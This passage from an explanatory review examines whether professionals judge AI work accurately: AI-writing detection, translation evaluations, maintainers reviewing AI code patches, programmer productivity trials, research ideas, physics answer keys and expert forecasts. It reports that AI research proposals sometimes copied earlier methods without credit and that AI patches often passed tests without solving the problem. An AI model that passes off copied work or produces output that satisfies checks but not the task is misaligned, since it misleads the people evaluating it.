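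| Frequent AI writers, articles | 92.7% | 3.3% | 89% |

Five people are too few to show that all frequent users are this good, especially since the researchers recruited four of them because they resembled an earlier participant who had done very well. One of the five later caught only 16.7% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer model at the time, and none of those it had written to sound more human.

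Using AI or understanding it technically may not be enough to recognize its writing either. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) tested 69 people with machine learning expertise. All had used language models, and 71% reported good or in-depth knowledge of them. They could not reliably tell which abstracts of machine learning papers were AI-written, even though the AI was a small model from 2024. Abstracts are short and follow strict conventions, so they may contain fewer signs of AI than a magazine article. The ability to spot AI writing may also come from regularly editing it rather than from knowing how the models work.

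All of Russell and colleagues' AI articles came from models released in 2024, and people may find text from newer models harder to recognise. But AI writing still has a distinctive style that people could learn to recognise, even if most professionals miss it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones. A rater working at home could also ask a chatbot who wrote a text.

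### What only random labels can settle

Randomly assigning source labels to the answers would have shown whether the clinicians' ratings depended on who they thought had written them. Analyzing the clinicians' own guesses about the source can't establish this, however large the sample, because those guesses weren't randomly assigned.

Akpinar and colleagues disclosed each abstract's source to some readers, chosen at random, and left the others to guess. This can show whether disclosure changes ratings. But because every disclosed label was true, the experiment can't show how the same abstract would have scored under the opposite label.

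The most informative design varies the label and the true source separately, as *Man vs. machine* did with blog posts about research. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) used this design for relationship advice, which is close to what the Swedish-speaking clinicians judged. Participants rated the AI's advice higher in overall quality whether it was labelled as AI or human. The researchers had expected the AI label to lower ratings, and they present their results as a challenge to earlier reports of bias against AI. But 31% of participants failed a recall check, which suggests that many had not taken in the label and so could not have shown any bias it might cause.

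Someone who recognises AI writing will not believe a label that credits it to a person, so studies that use false labels may understate the bias of the most experienced AI users. Blinding also works worst for these raters.

Randomly assigning source labels can show whether raters' beliefs about the source change their ratings, but not whether poor quality makes them suspect AI. To test that, researchers would have to change a text's quality without changing its style, for example by inserting a wrong drug dose into otherwise identical advice. If clinicians then attributed the flawed version to AI more often, they would be inferring the source from the mistake.

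## Do professionals see faults that others miss?

Professionals often see faults that others miss. In 2018, professional translators preferred human translations of news articles to machine translations that bilingual crowd workers had scored just as highly. In a March 2026 study, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that had passed automated tests. Researchers in both fields have also asked specialists to name the faults they see, which lets others check whether the faults are real.

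### Microsoft's claim of human parity

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hassan, Aue and colleagues reported that Microsoft's new system translated Chinese news as well as professional translators did. They defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for machine and human translations of the same text. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence at a time with an English translation, and rated how accurately it conveyed the meaning on a scale from 0 to 100. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0, and a human translation that Microsoft had commissioned averaged 68.5.

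Under this definition, raters who can't see the difference between two translations make parity easier to reach. To guard against careless raters, Hassan and colleagues added deliberately damaged translations, excluded anyone who failed to notice them, and repeated the evaluation on several samples of sentences. But a careful rater can spot a damaged sentence and still miss a subtle mistranslation.

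The result also depended on which human translation the system had to match. The official English version of the same texts, from the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), scored only 62.1 on average. Hassan and colleagues knew it contained errors and commissioned a better one, which made their own test harder to pass.

### Whole articles instead of single sentences

Two teams re-examined the claim within months, using the translations Microsoft had released. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, hired professional translators with an average of nearly 14 years' experience. The translators compared a human and a machine translation of either a single sentence or an entire article, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Some had the Chinese original and judged accuracy, while others saw only the English and judged how good it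 was. The table leaves out ties.

| What the translators judged | Chose human | Chose machine | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 86 | 103 | 46% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 104 | 74 | 58% |
| English, single sentences | 106 | 66 | 62% |
| English, whole articles | 99 | 44 | 69% |

When the translators judged the accuracy of single sentences, they had no significant preference, so expertise alone was not enough to overturn Microsoft's result. They preferred the human version once they could read the whole article. The rise from 46% to 58% is roughly 2.5 times its standard error, but this calculation treats the judgments as independent, and a handful of translators made all of them. The rise in their preference for the human English could be chance, but they preferred it even in single sentences.

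In a six-sentence article about a new app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one of those sentences may accept the name, but someone reading the whole article would think it was about three different apps.

Microsoft's system made this kind of error because it translated each sentence separately. Context may matter less when judging newer systems, which can process a whole document. Ahrii Kim's paper in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025) is titled *Context Is Ubiquitous, but Rarely Changes Judgments*.

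### The raters and the original language

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that about half of the Chinese sentences in the test were originally English news. WMT's organisers had translated them into Chinese, so Microsoft's system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which should make it easier for a machine to translate.

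Toral and colleagues showed five people each sentence with its neighbouring sentences and asked them to rank the human translation, Microsoft's and Google's. The human translation ranked significantly above Microsoft's when the text was originally Chinese, but not when it was originally English. The crowd workers' scores show a similar pattern. When Toral and colleagues analysed the originally Chinese sentences separately, they found that the crowd workers had rated the human translation significantly higher than Microsoft's, by about 5 points out of 100. The crowd workers had therefore noticed some of the difference, but the overall results hid it because they included the easier sentences originally written in English.

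Two of the five evaluators were professional translators. The other three were bilingual researchers in language technology with no translation qualifications. On the originally Chinese text, the professionals put the human translation 1.05 points ahead of Microsoft's machine translation on a scale calculated from the rankings. The researchers put it 0.38 points ahead, a difference that was not statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more than the researchers did, scoring 0.25 against 0.13 on a measure where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

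These figures suggest that the professionals saw real differences, since purely personal tastes would not make two people agree more often. But agreement of 0.25 is still low, and translators might share a taste they learned in training. The comparison also involves only five people. All three researchers were native Chinese speakers judging English, while one of the professionals was a native English speaker, so some of the gap may come from knowledge of English rather than skill in translation.

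### Marking each error

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, made a much larger comparison, using human and machine translations from WMT's 2020 evaluation. Crowd workers and professional translators rated the same translations on the same scale, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for perfect. The professionals did not know which translations were human. The table shows some of the English-to-German results.

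| Translation | Crowd workers (0–6) | Professionals (0–6) | Error points (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Weakest machine | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

The crowd workers saw little difference between the best machine and the humans. Professionals rated that machine more than a point lower than the crowd workers did, but rated the human translations only 0.15 to 0.72 points lower. For Chinese to English, crowd workers ranked a machine first and the two human translations second and seventh out of ten, while professionals ranked both human translations above every machine.

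The error points in the table come from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a method in which raters mark individual errors instead of choosing an overall score. In Freitag and colleagues' version, a translator reads each segment, usually a sentence, in the context of the full document. They highlight every error, up to five, and give each one a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A major error could mislead the reader and adds 5 points. A minor error is noticeable but doesn't change the meaning, and adds 1 point, or 0.1 if it is only punctuation. A segment too garbled to analyse scores 25, the worst possible score.

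Here is an invented example. The German sentence "Die Stadt hat den Bau der Brücke eingestellt, weil das Geld fehlt" means that the city has halted construction of the bridge for lack of money. Suppose a system translates it as "The city has adjusted the construction of the bridge because the money is missing ." A translator might mark three errors:

| Marked text | Category | Severity | Points |
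|---|---|---|---|
| "adjusted" | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| "the money is missing" | Awkward style | Minor | 1 |
| Space before the full stop | Punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 6.1 |

The German verb can mean "adjust" or "halt", so anyone with a dictionary can check the main objection. Someone who read only the English would find the sentence plausible.

Three translators mark each segment, and they may disagree. The second might call "the money is missing" a major error because it suggests theft, for a total of 10.1. The third might agree with the first but miss the space, for a total of 6.0. The segment's score is the average of the three totals, (6.1 + 10.1 + 6.0) / 3 = 7.4, and a system's score is the average over all its segments.

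By this measure, machine translations from English to German averaged 2.4 error points per segment, compared with 0.8 for the two ordinary human translations. Mistranslations accounted for more than half of the machines' points, so the professionals gave low ratings mostly because of errors in meaning rather than style.

WMT's original evaluation had ranked the systems very differently. For Chinese to English, its crowd workers had put the human translation last of nine. Their lack of expertise may be one reason, but another may be that they compared each translation with another English version instead of with the Chinese.

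Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. This may be another reason why non-specialists misjudge good work. In the English-to-German table, crowd workers ranked the paraphrase below the best machine, while professionals ranked it above every machine. The study's linguists had produced the paraphrase by rewording an existing translation as much as possible, and a translator can recognise that a free rendering still means the same thing.

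### Fifteen recent novels

AI translation has improved greatly since 2020. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, tested it on the openings of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels, each opening about 8,000 words long in its published English translation. A team of AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 translated, criticised and revised the text to produce a second English version.

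The judges were 15 keen readers, not professional translators, who said they read 12 to 120 books a year. Each reader judged two books and each book had two readers, making 30 comparisons. They read both versions of a book from start to finish without being told which was which, then said which one they would rather continue. After a day's break, they compared the versions side by side in passages of about 300 words, highlighting good and poor phrasing.

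After reading the full openings, readers chose the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons (63%), which could be chance. In the close reading, they chose it in 522 of 772 (68%), a statistically significant preference. The two shares are similar, and the larger number of judgments in the close reading made the preference easier to detect, so these results do not show that close reading changed readers' minds.

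Close reading did reveal more faults in the AI translations. Readers marked 101 words per thousand as poor in the AI translations and 43 in the human ones. They marked at least a tenth of the words as poor in 42% of the AI passages, compared with 12% of the human passages. But the results varied greatly by book, and for one novel readers preferred the AI version in 88% of their choices.

Readers preferred the version they believed was human in 28 of the 30 full comparisons, including all 11 in which they preferred the AI's. They identified the AI version correctly in only 17. As with the psychologists' ratings of advice columns, either the belief or the preference may have come first. If belief alone had decided every choice, readers would have preferred the human translation in about 17 of 30 comparisons, or 57%. In the close reading they preferred it 68% of the time, so they were probably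 also responding to the text, unless they had changed their minds about who wrote it.

These readers judged the English without seeing the original, so they would have missed a mistranslation that read well. A professional translator might have found more faults, or been more forgiving of an awkward phrase that followed the original closely. The study didn't test either possibility.

AI did much worse in a small trial of translation into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese. Five native speakers preferred the human translation of 103 of the 111 passages. In Polish, for example, the human translator used the ordinary word for an obituary, while the AI wrote a phrase meaning "posthumous press articles". Some of these readers were researchers or volunteers, and the trial covered only two books, so it is weak evidence about the size of the gap.

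### What automatic judges prefer

Ferstler and colleagues also scored the English passages with three automatic metrics, all of which rated the AI translations higher than the human ones. One metric, which uses an AI model to answer questions about a translation's quality, gave the AI versions an average of 0.996 out of 1 and the human versions 0.920. Agreement between the metrics and readers' choices ranged from almost none to clearly negative.

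The metrics may penalise translators for moving away from the original wording. Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, studied one of the three metrics on translations of 106 novels and found that it gave slightly lower scores to paragraphs whose grammar was closer to that of text originally written in English. The correlation was very weak (−0.04 overall), so it can explain only a little of the disagreement with readers.

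*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an AI judge that rated the latest entries at WMT, a machine translation conference. Machine translations corrected by people had the best average rank, 1.3, while human translations written from scratch averaged 13.3. The judge may have been right to prefer the more polished text, or it may have favoured translations that stay close to the original. According to the paper, only human judgments can settle this.

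WMT's evaluations suggest that machines have closed much of the gap with human translators on general texts. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) placed human translations in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs. In the other 4, at least one machine did reliably better. The paper described English-to-Spanish translation as close to flawless. The following year's task, reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), used harder texts, and professional annotators marked errors in the output of 60 systems.

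Annotators still find many errors on the harder texts. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that annotators in WMT's 2026 evaluation marked 561,481 errors across 48 systems and graded 49% of those errors as major. This total includes weak systems, so it doesn't show how often the best ones fail. It also can't be compared directly with totals from earlier years. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on a new translation model from the AI company Cohere, describes one older WMT test as mostly solved and the 2026 test as much harder.

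### Patches that passed the tests

Automated tests of AI-written code can also miss faults that specialists see. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI system writes a patch for each problem, and automated tests check whether it works.

METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of these projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged, and said whether they would accept each patch or request changes. METR told the maintainers that some patches were human-written but not which ones, whereas the programmers in the label experiments were told a source. In the main analysis, maintainers reviewed only the AI patches that had passed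 the tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Some rejections may reflect differences of opinion or changes in a project's standards since the original decision. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they would normally use. They estimated that the human patches were on average 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of their objections were probably minor.

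METR used the human patches as a baseline for this strictness:

Adjusted acceptance = AI acceptance / human acceptance

If maintainers accept an AI system's patches for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 34% / 68% = 50%, meaning that they accept its work half as often as human work that was good enough to merge.

Averaged over five models, the acceptance rate for AI patches was about 35 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24 points below it afterward. Nearly a third of the apparent gap was therefore due to the maintainers' strictness with everyone. The adjustment is imprecise because it depends on 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be between about 55% and 81%, which by a rough calculation would put the gap between 16 and 30 points.

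Maintainers recorded one main reason for all but a few rejections. Some patches failed to solve the problem or contained bugs, and some broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were badly written, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the tests more often than its predecessor's, but maintainers also found that more of them did not work. Later Anthropic models improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker.

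If a patch passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem, another programmer can confirm the failure by running the code. Such patches are therefore strong evidence that the maintainers saw something the tests missed. Complaints about quality are harder to verify, and METR thinks better instructions might have prevented many of them.

The conditions were unequal in other ways too. Each AI system had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their patches after review. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to overlook a lack of tests, though a good patch normally includes them. Maintainers may also have recognised some human patches that their projects had already merged. That would have made AI look worse by comparison, but it can't have helped the human patches very much, since the maintainers rejected about a third of them.

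Estimates of what AI can do depend heavily on how its work is judged. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 50 minutes when the work was graded by tests and 8 minutes when it was graded by maintainers. Both figures are uncertain because the benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths.

All five models date from 2024 and 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the study is poor evidence about the quality of current AI code, though newer benchmarks such as FrontierCode also assess whether a maintainer would merge the work. The study is better evidence that passing a test can be very different from satisfying a specialist.

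### Sharper perception or prejudice?

If a specialist's low rating is accurate, they should be able to point to a fault that a colleague can confirm. MQM helps by separating errors from preferences. A translator who only dislikes a phrase can mark it as neutral, which deducts no points. Likewise, a maintainer's complaint about style is easier to verify if they cite a project's written rule than if they only call the code ugly.

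But specialists who find real faults in AI work may still be prejudiced against it. A reviewer who distrusts AI may search its work more thoroughly and find genuine errors that they would miss in a colleague's work. Researchers therefore need to check whether specialists judge human work just as harshly.

The professional translators criticised human translations when they deserved it. Freitag and colleagues' raters gave human translations more error points than machine translations for adding information that was not in the original and, in Chinese to English, for leaving information out. In Toral and colleagues' study, the human translation of a sentence about renovating a loft left out the word "loft". Both professionals ranked it below Microsoft's translation, while one of the three researchers rated the two as equal.

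Specialists are equally harsh on AI and human work if they deduct the same marks for the same fault. The total marks may still differ, because the work may differ in quality. Specialists also vary in severity without being prejudiced. Freitag and colleagues' strictest Chinese-to-English rater gave an average of 6.27 error points and the most lenient gave 3.50, although they had similar workloads. If the strict rater had marked only AI work and the lenient one only human work, the difference in their scores could have been mistaken for a difference in quality.

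A direct test would be to plant the same error in human and AI work and see how often specialists catch it in each. If specialists who knew which work came from AI caught the error more often there, they would be applying a double standard, even if every fault they named was real. None of these translation or programming studies ran such a test.

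## Do professionals' ratings and forecasts match measured results?

Professionals' judgments of AI often don't match measured results. They sometimes overrate AI and sometimes underrate it. In early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. Reviewers rated an AI's research ideas above human ones, but the advantage disappeared once researchers carried them out. Physicists underrated AI when they marked its correct answers wrong because their own solutions contained errors. Several groups of experts expected AI to need years for results that it reached within months.

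Few studies check professional judgment against an independent result, such as the time a task took, the outcome of an experiment or a corrected calculation. These studies come from different fields and years, so they can't show how often professionals are wrong overall.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 programmers who took part worked regularly on large open-source projects and had done so for five years on average. They listed real jobs from their projects, such as bugs to fix, and completed 246 of them. For each job, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

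Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time a task took by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and offered to pay them for accuracy. The table converts each figure to minutes for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

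| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured time | 119 |

Both the programmers and the outsiders overrated the AI, but the programmers, who knew the work, overrated it less. This fits the common observation that specialists are less impressed by AI than outsiders are. The comparison is rough, because the programmers made predictions about their own tasks one at a time, while the outsiders predicted a single average for projects they had only read about.

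A programmer can use a tool for dozens of hours without noticing that it slows them down, because they do each task only once and never find out how long it would have taken without it. The programmers misjudged the difference that AI made, but they were reasonably good at telling long tasks from short ones. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI.

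Screen recordings suggest that, with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for working faster, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explained the result.

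The programmers also reported the measured times themselves. This is a weakness, but a smaller one than it seems, because recording the time spent on a finished task is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken under other conditions. Careless reporting could create a false slowdown only if the programmers overstated their times more with AI than without it.

The trial involved unusual work, on projects that averaged more than a million lines of code, had strict standards, and were very familiar to the programmers. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues warn that AI might have saved a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code, even in early 2025.

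### What happened with newer tools

A second trial did not reproduce the slowdown found in the first. METR (2026) reported in February on this trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and newer AI tools. Among the 10 who had also taken part in the first trial, using AI changed the time per task by an estimated −18% (confidence interval −38% to +9%). Among the 47 new recruits, the change was −4% (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own establishes that AI saved time.

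The first figure, from METR, means that a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 82 minutes with it. METR calls this "a speedup of -18%", which sounds like a slowdown, but the minus sign refers to the change in time taken.

The real savings were probably larger, because the trial often missed the programmers and tasks that would have benefited most from AI. Many programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

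METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so programmers lost less money by refusing. Some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken. METR considers the data very weak evidence of how much AI now speeds up programming, though it thinks the speedup has probably grown since early 2025.

The first trial is still good evidence that professionals can be wrong about whether AI is helping them at all, but it is poor evidence that programmers overrate AI today. Some have told METR that they now save a great deal of time. They may be right, but programmers' impressions were unreliable in early 2025. Their refusal to work without AI is harder to dismiss, because it cost them money. However, people might also give up money to avoid tedious work that they could do just as fast by hand.

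### Research ideas before and after the experiments

The programmers knew when they were using AI. Reviewers can also overrate AI work when they don't know that AI produced it, especially if its quality is hard to judge until someone tries it.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared human and AI research ideas in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle human language. Forty-nine researchers each wrote a proposal. An AI system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced proposals on the same topics by generating 4,000 rough ideas per topic, discarding the many duplicates and ranking the rest. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and one of the researchers running the study checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, experts could tell the AI proposals from the human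 ones only half the time, no better than guessing.

Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals, which were in their own field, without knowing which came from the AI. They judged the AI's ideas significantly more novel than the human ones, though perhaps slightly less feasible, and showed no sign of preferring human work.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had other researchers carry out some of the ideas to test how good they were. Each of the 43 researchers chose a topic and was randomly assigned an idea on it. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI one. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper, and could not change the central method. Fifty-eight reviewers then rated the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10 for the 43 ideas before and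 after the experiments.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. Their overall score fell most, closely followed by effectiveness, where the reviewers had first guessed whether an idea would work and later saw the results. The human ideas ended with higher averages on every measure, but with only 43 projects, those final differences could be due to chance. Most of the differences are significant in a second analysis that counts all 181 reviews separately, but that analysis overstates the evidence because four or five people reviewed each project and their opinions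 of it are not independent. The first reviewers probably overrated the AI's ideas relative to the human ones, but nobody knows which set was better.

Poor execution of the AI ideas probably doesn't explain the fall. Reviewers rated the two sets of projects about equally on code quality and faithfulness to the original proposal. People with AI ideas did spend less time on them, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the other group. This may have hurt their results, or the ideas may have needed less work.

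The final scores are still opinions, and they came from different reviewers. But the second group saw experimental results, so they were less likely to rate an idea highly if it hadn't worked. Si and colleagues found that these reviewers considered more factors and noticed weaknesses that the first group had missed.

Experts were not much better at picking out individual good ideas. In most cases, an idea's score beforehand was only weakly related to its score afterwards, and the AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting tended to be rated among the less exciting ones later. The reviewers' mistakes about human ideas roughly cancelled out, except in the overall score, while most of their mistakes about AI ideas were in the AI's favour. This may be because the AI was good at producing ideas that sound new and promising, which is easier than producing ideas that work. Polished prose can't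 be the main reason, since all the proposals had been put into the same style.

The system ran on a model from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the quality of current AI research ideas. But they show that qualified specialists can rate AI too highly, even in a blind comparison that the researchers took unusual care to make fair.

### Copied ideas that looked new

Some of the AI's ideas were not new. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that AI research documents had copied from earlier work and to look for the source. Most of the 50 documents were proposals newly generated with Si and colleagues' system. The set also included the four AI proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers.

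The experts concluded that 18 of the 50 documents (36%) had copied a method outright or taken a significant part of it from a few earlier papers without credit. The researchers who wrote the earlier papers confirmed 12 of these cases (24% of all 50 documents). Gupta and Pruthi could not reach them in the other six. Two of the four published examples were among the confirmed cases.

Si and colleagues asked reviewers how novel each proposal was, but didn't tell them to suspect copying. A reviewer can check an argument by reading it carefully, but judging novelty requires knowing what has already been published, and no specialist has read all of it. A reworded idea from an obscure source will therefore look original. The AI system searched for similar papers and discarded proposals that resembled them too closely, but the copied documents passed this check too.

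Like the doctors who accepted wrong advice about an X-ray, the reviewers of research ideas missed faults in work that looked competent. But Gupta and Pruthi didn't ask anyone to search for copying in human proposals, so we don't know whether AI proposals copy more often than human ones. Human researchers also reuse each other's methods, sometimes without knowing it. People told to expect copying will probably find more of it, and the researchers whose earlier papers might have been copied had a reason to agree that they had been. Still, readers can compare the documents themselves, which makes the individual findings credible.

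### Correct answers marked wrong

Experts can also underrate AI when they judge its answers against their own. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), specialists contributed 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a solution. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less, and other physicists considerably longer. The researchers adapted the problems so that each answer was a number or list of numbers that was hard to guess, then compared the AI's answers with the experts'.

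With access to the web and other tools, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems. The researchers had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the specialists who had contributed those problems, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, all of those answers proved right. The one problem Astra failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and none of the other AI systems solved it either.

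An examiner with a faulty answer key will mark some correct answers wrong, even without any prejudice against AI. The better the AI is, the larger the share of its apparent mistakes that are really errors in the key. Suppose that 6% of the solutions in a key are wrong, and that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the experts'. An AI that gets half the problems wrong will be right in only about 6% of the cases where it disagrees with the key, while one that gets 2% wrong will be right in about 75% of them. A physicist who learned to distrust AI calculations when they were often wrong could therefore easily misjudge a newer system.

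Checking only the disagreements can raise the AI's score but never lower it. If Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, nobody would have noticed. Independent calculations are unlikely to produce the same wrong number, but some experts had used AI tools while working out their solutions, so the calculations were not always independent.

A larger audit suggests that faulty marking is common in physics tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined six widely used question sets. In the three sets based on existing exercises and exams, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had apparently failed 152 questions at every attempt. The physicists found that the model was wrong on only four of them.

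Many of the others had nothing to do with professional judgment. One question asked for the tension in a rope tied around three balls, each of weight P. The AI answered P/(3√6), but the marking software awarded no points because the key gave the same quantity as √6P/18. A physicist would have seen immediately that the answer was right.

The sets written by specialists are more relevant. One consists of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, the physics of solids and liquids. The auditors corrected 29 of the problems or their solutions and removed one problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score then rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same marking procedure. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, its score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The 78.7% covers only 116 of the original 202 questions, so it can't be compared directly with the 47.3%.

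These audits could overstate the AI's accuracy. The auditors could see its answers, and a fluent derivation might persuade a physicist that the question was flawed. For most of the sets, they checked only answers that had been marked wrong, so they would have missed wrong answers that a faulty key had marked right. Even so, they found many errors in the keys, and other physicists can check each one.

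An AI that disagrees with an expert is not always right, as Paul Torrey's objection to the list of supposed astrophysics errors suggests. But when a calculation has one correct answer, physicists can settle a disagreement by redoing the calculation.

### Forecasts that AI overtook

Forecasts are easier to check than ratings if the forecaster names a date and a measurable result. Many experts who made such forecasts expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

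In the survey for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test on troubleshooting experiments. The median answer was after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, this happened in the months after the survey, so the experts were wrong about the near future rather than about AI's abilities at the time.

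In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in other areas, about several kinds of technology. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with what happened. AI reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Averaged over this and three results on standard AI tests, the experts gave a probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

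Events with an 8.6% chance sometimes happen, so an unlikely result doesn't prove that a forecast was bad. All four results also depended on the same rapid progress in language models, so they aren't four separate surprises. But the participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. On AI, the experts were too cautious but less so than the superforecasters, just as METR's programmers were less wrong than the economists.

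Later panels made similar mistakes. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI solved one of them, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. The experts were right that this was more likely than not, but their 60%, if spread evenly over the 15 years, gives only about a 4% chance in any one year.

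In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The longest such task was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Most of the forecast increase had happened in under three weeks, so the forecast can be right only if progress almost stops for the rest of the year.

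### Forecasters who came close

Not every group has underestimated AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which 421 people predicted AI's best scores on five tests by the end of 2025. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less.

| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
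| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the forecasts were almost exactly right, one was somewhat too high and two were too low. OpenAI announced much better scores on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified shortly after the survey opened, which helped some of the forecasters. The forecasters were also AI enthusiasts, recruited mainly through social media and an AI newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. This may explain why they underestimated AI less than other experts did, although those who expected slower progress did about as well as the rest.

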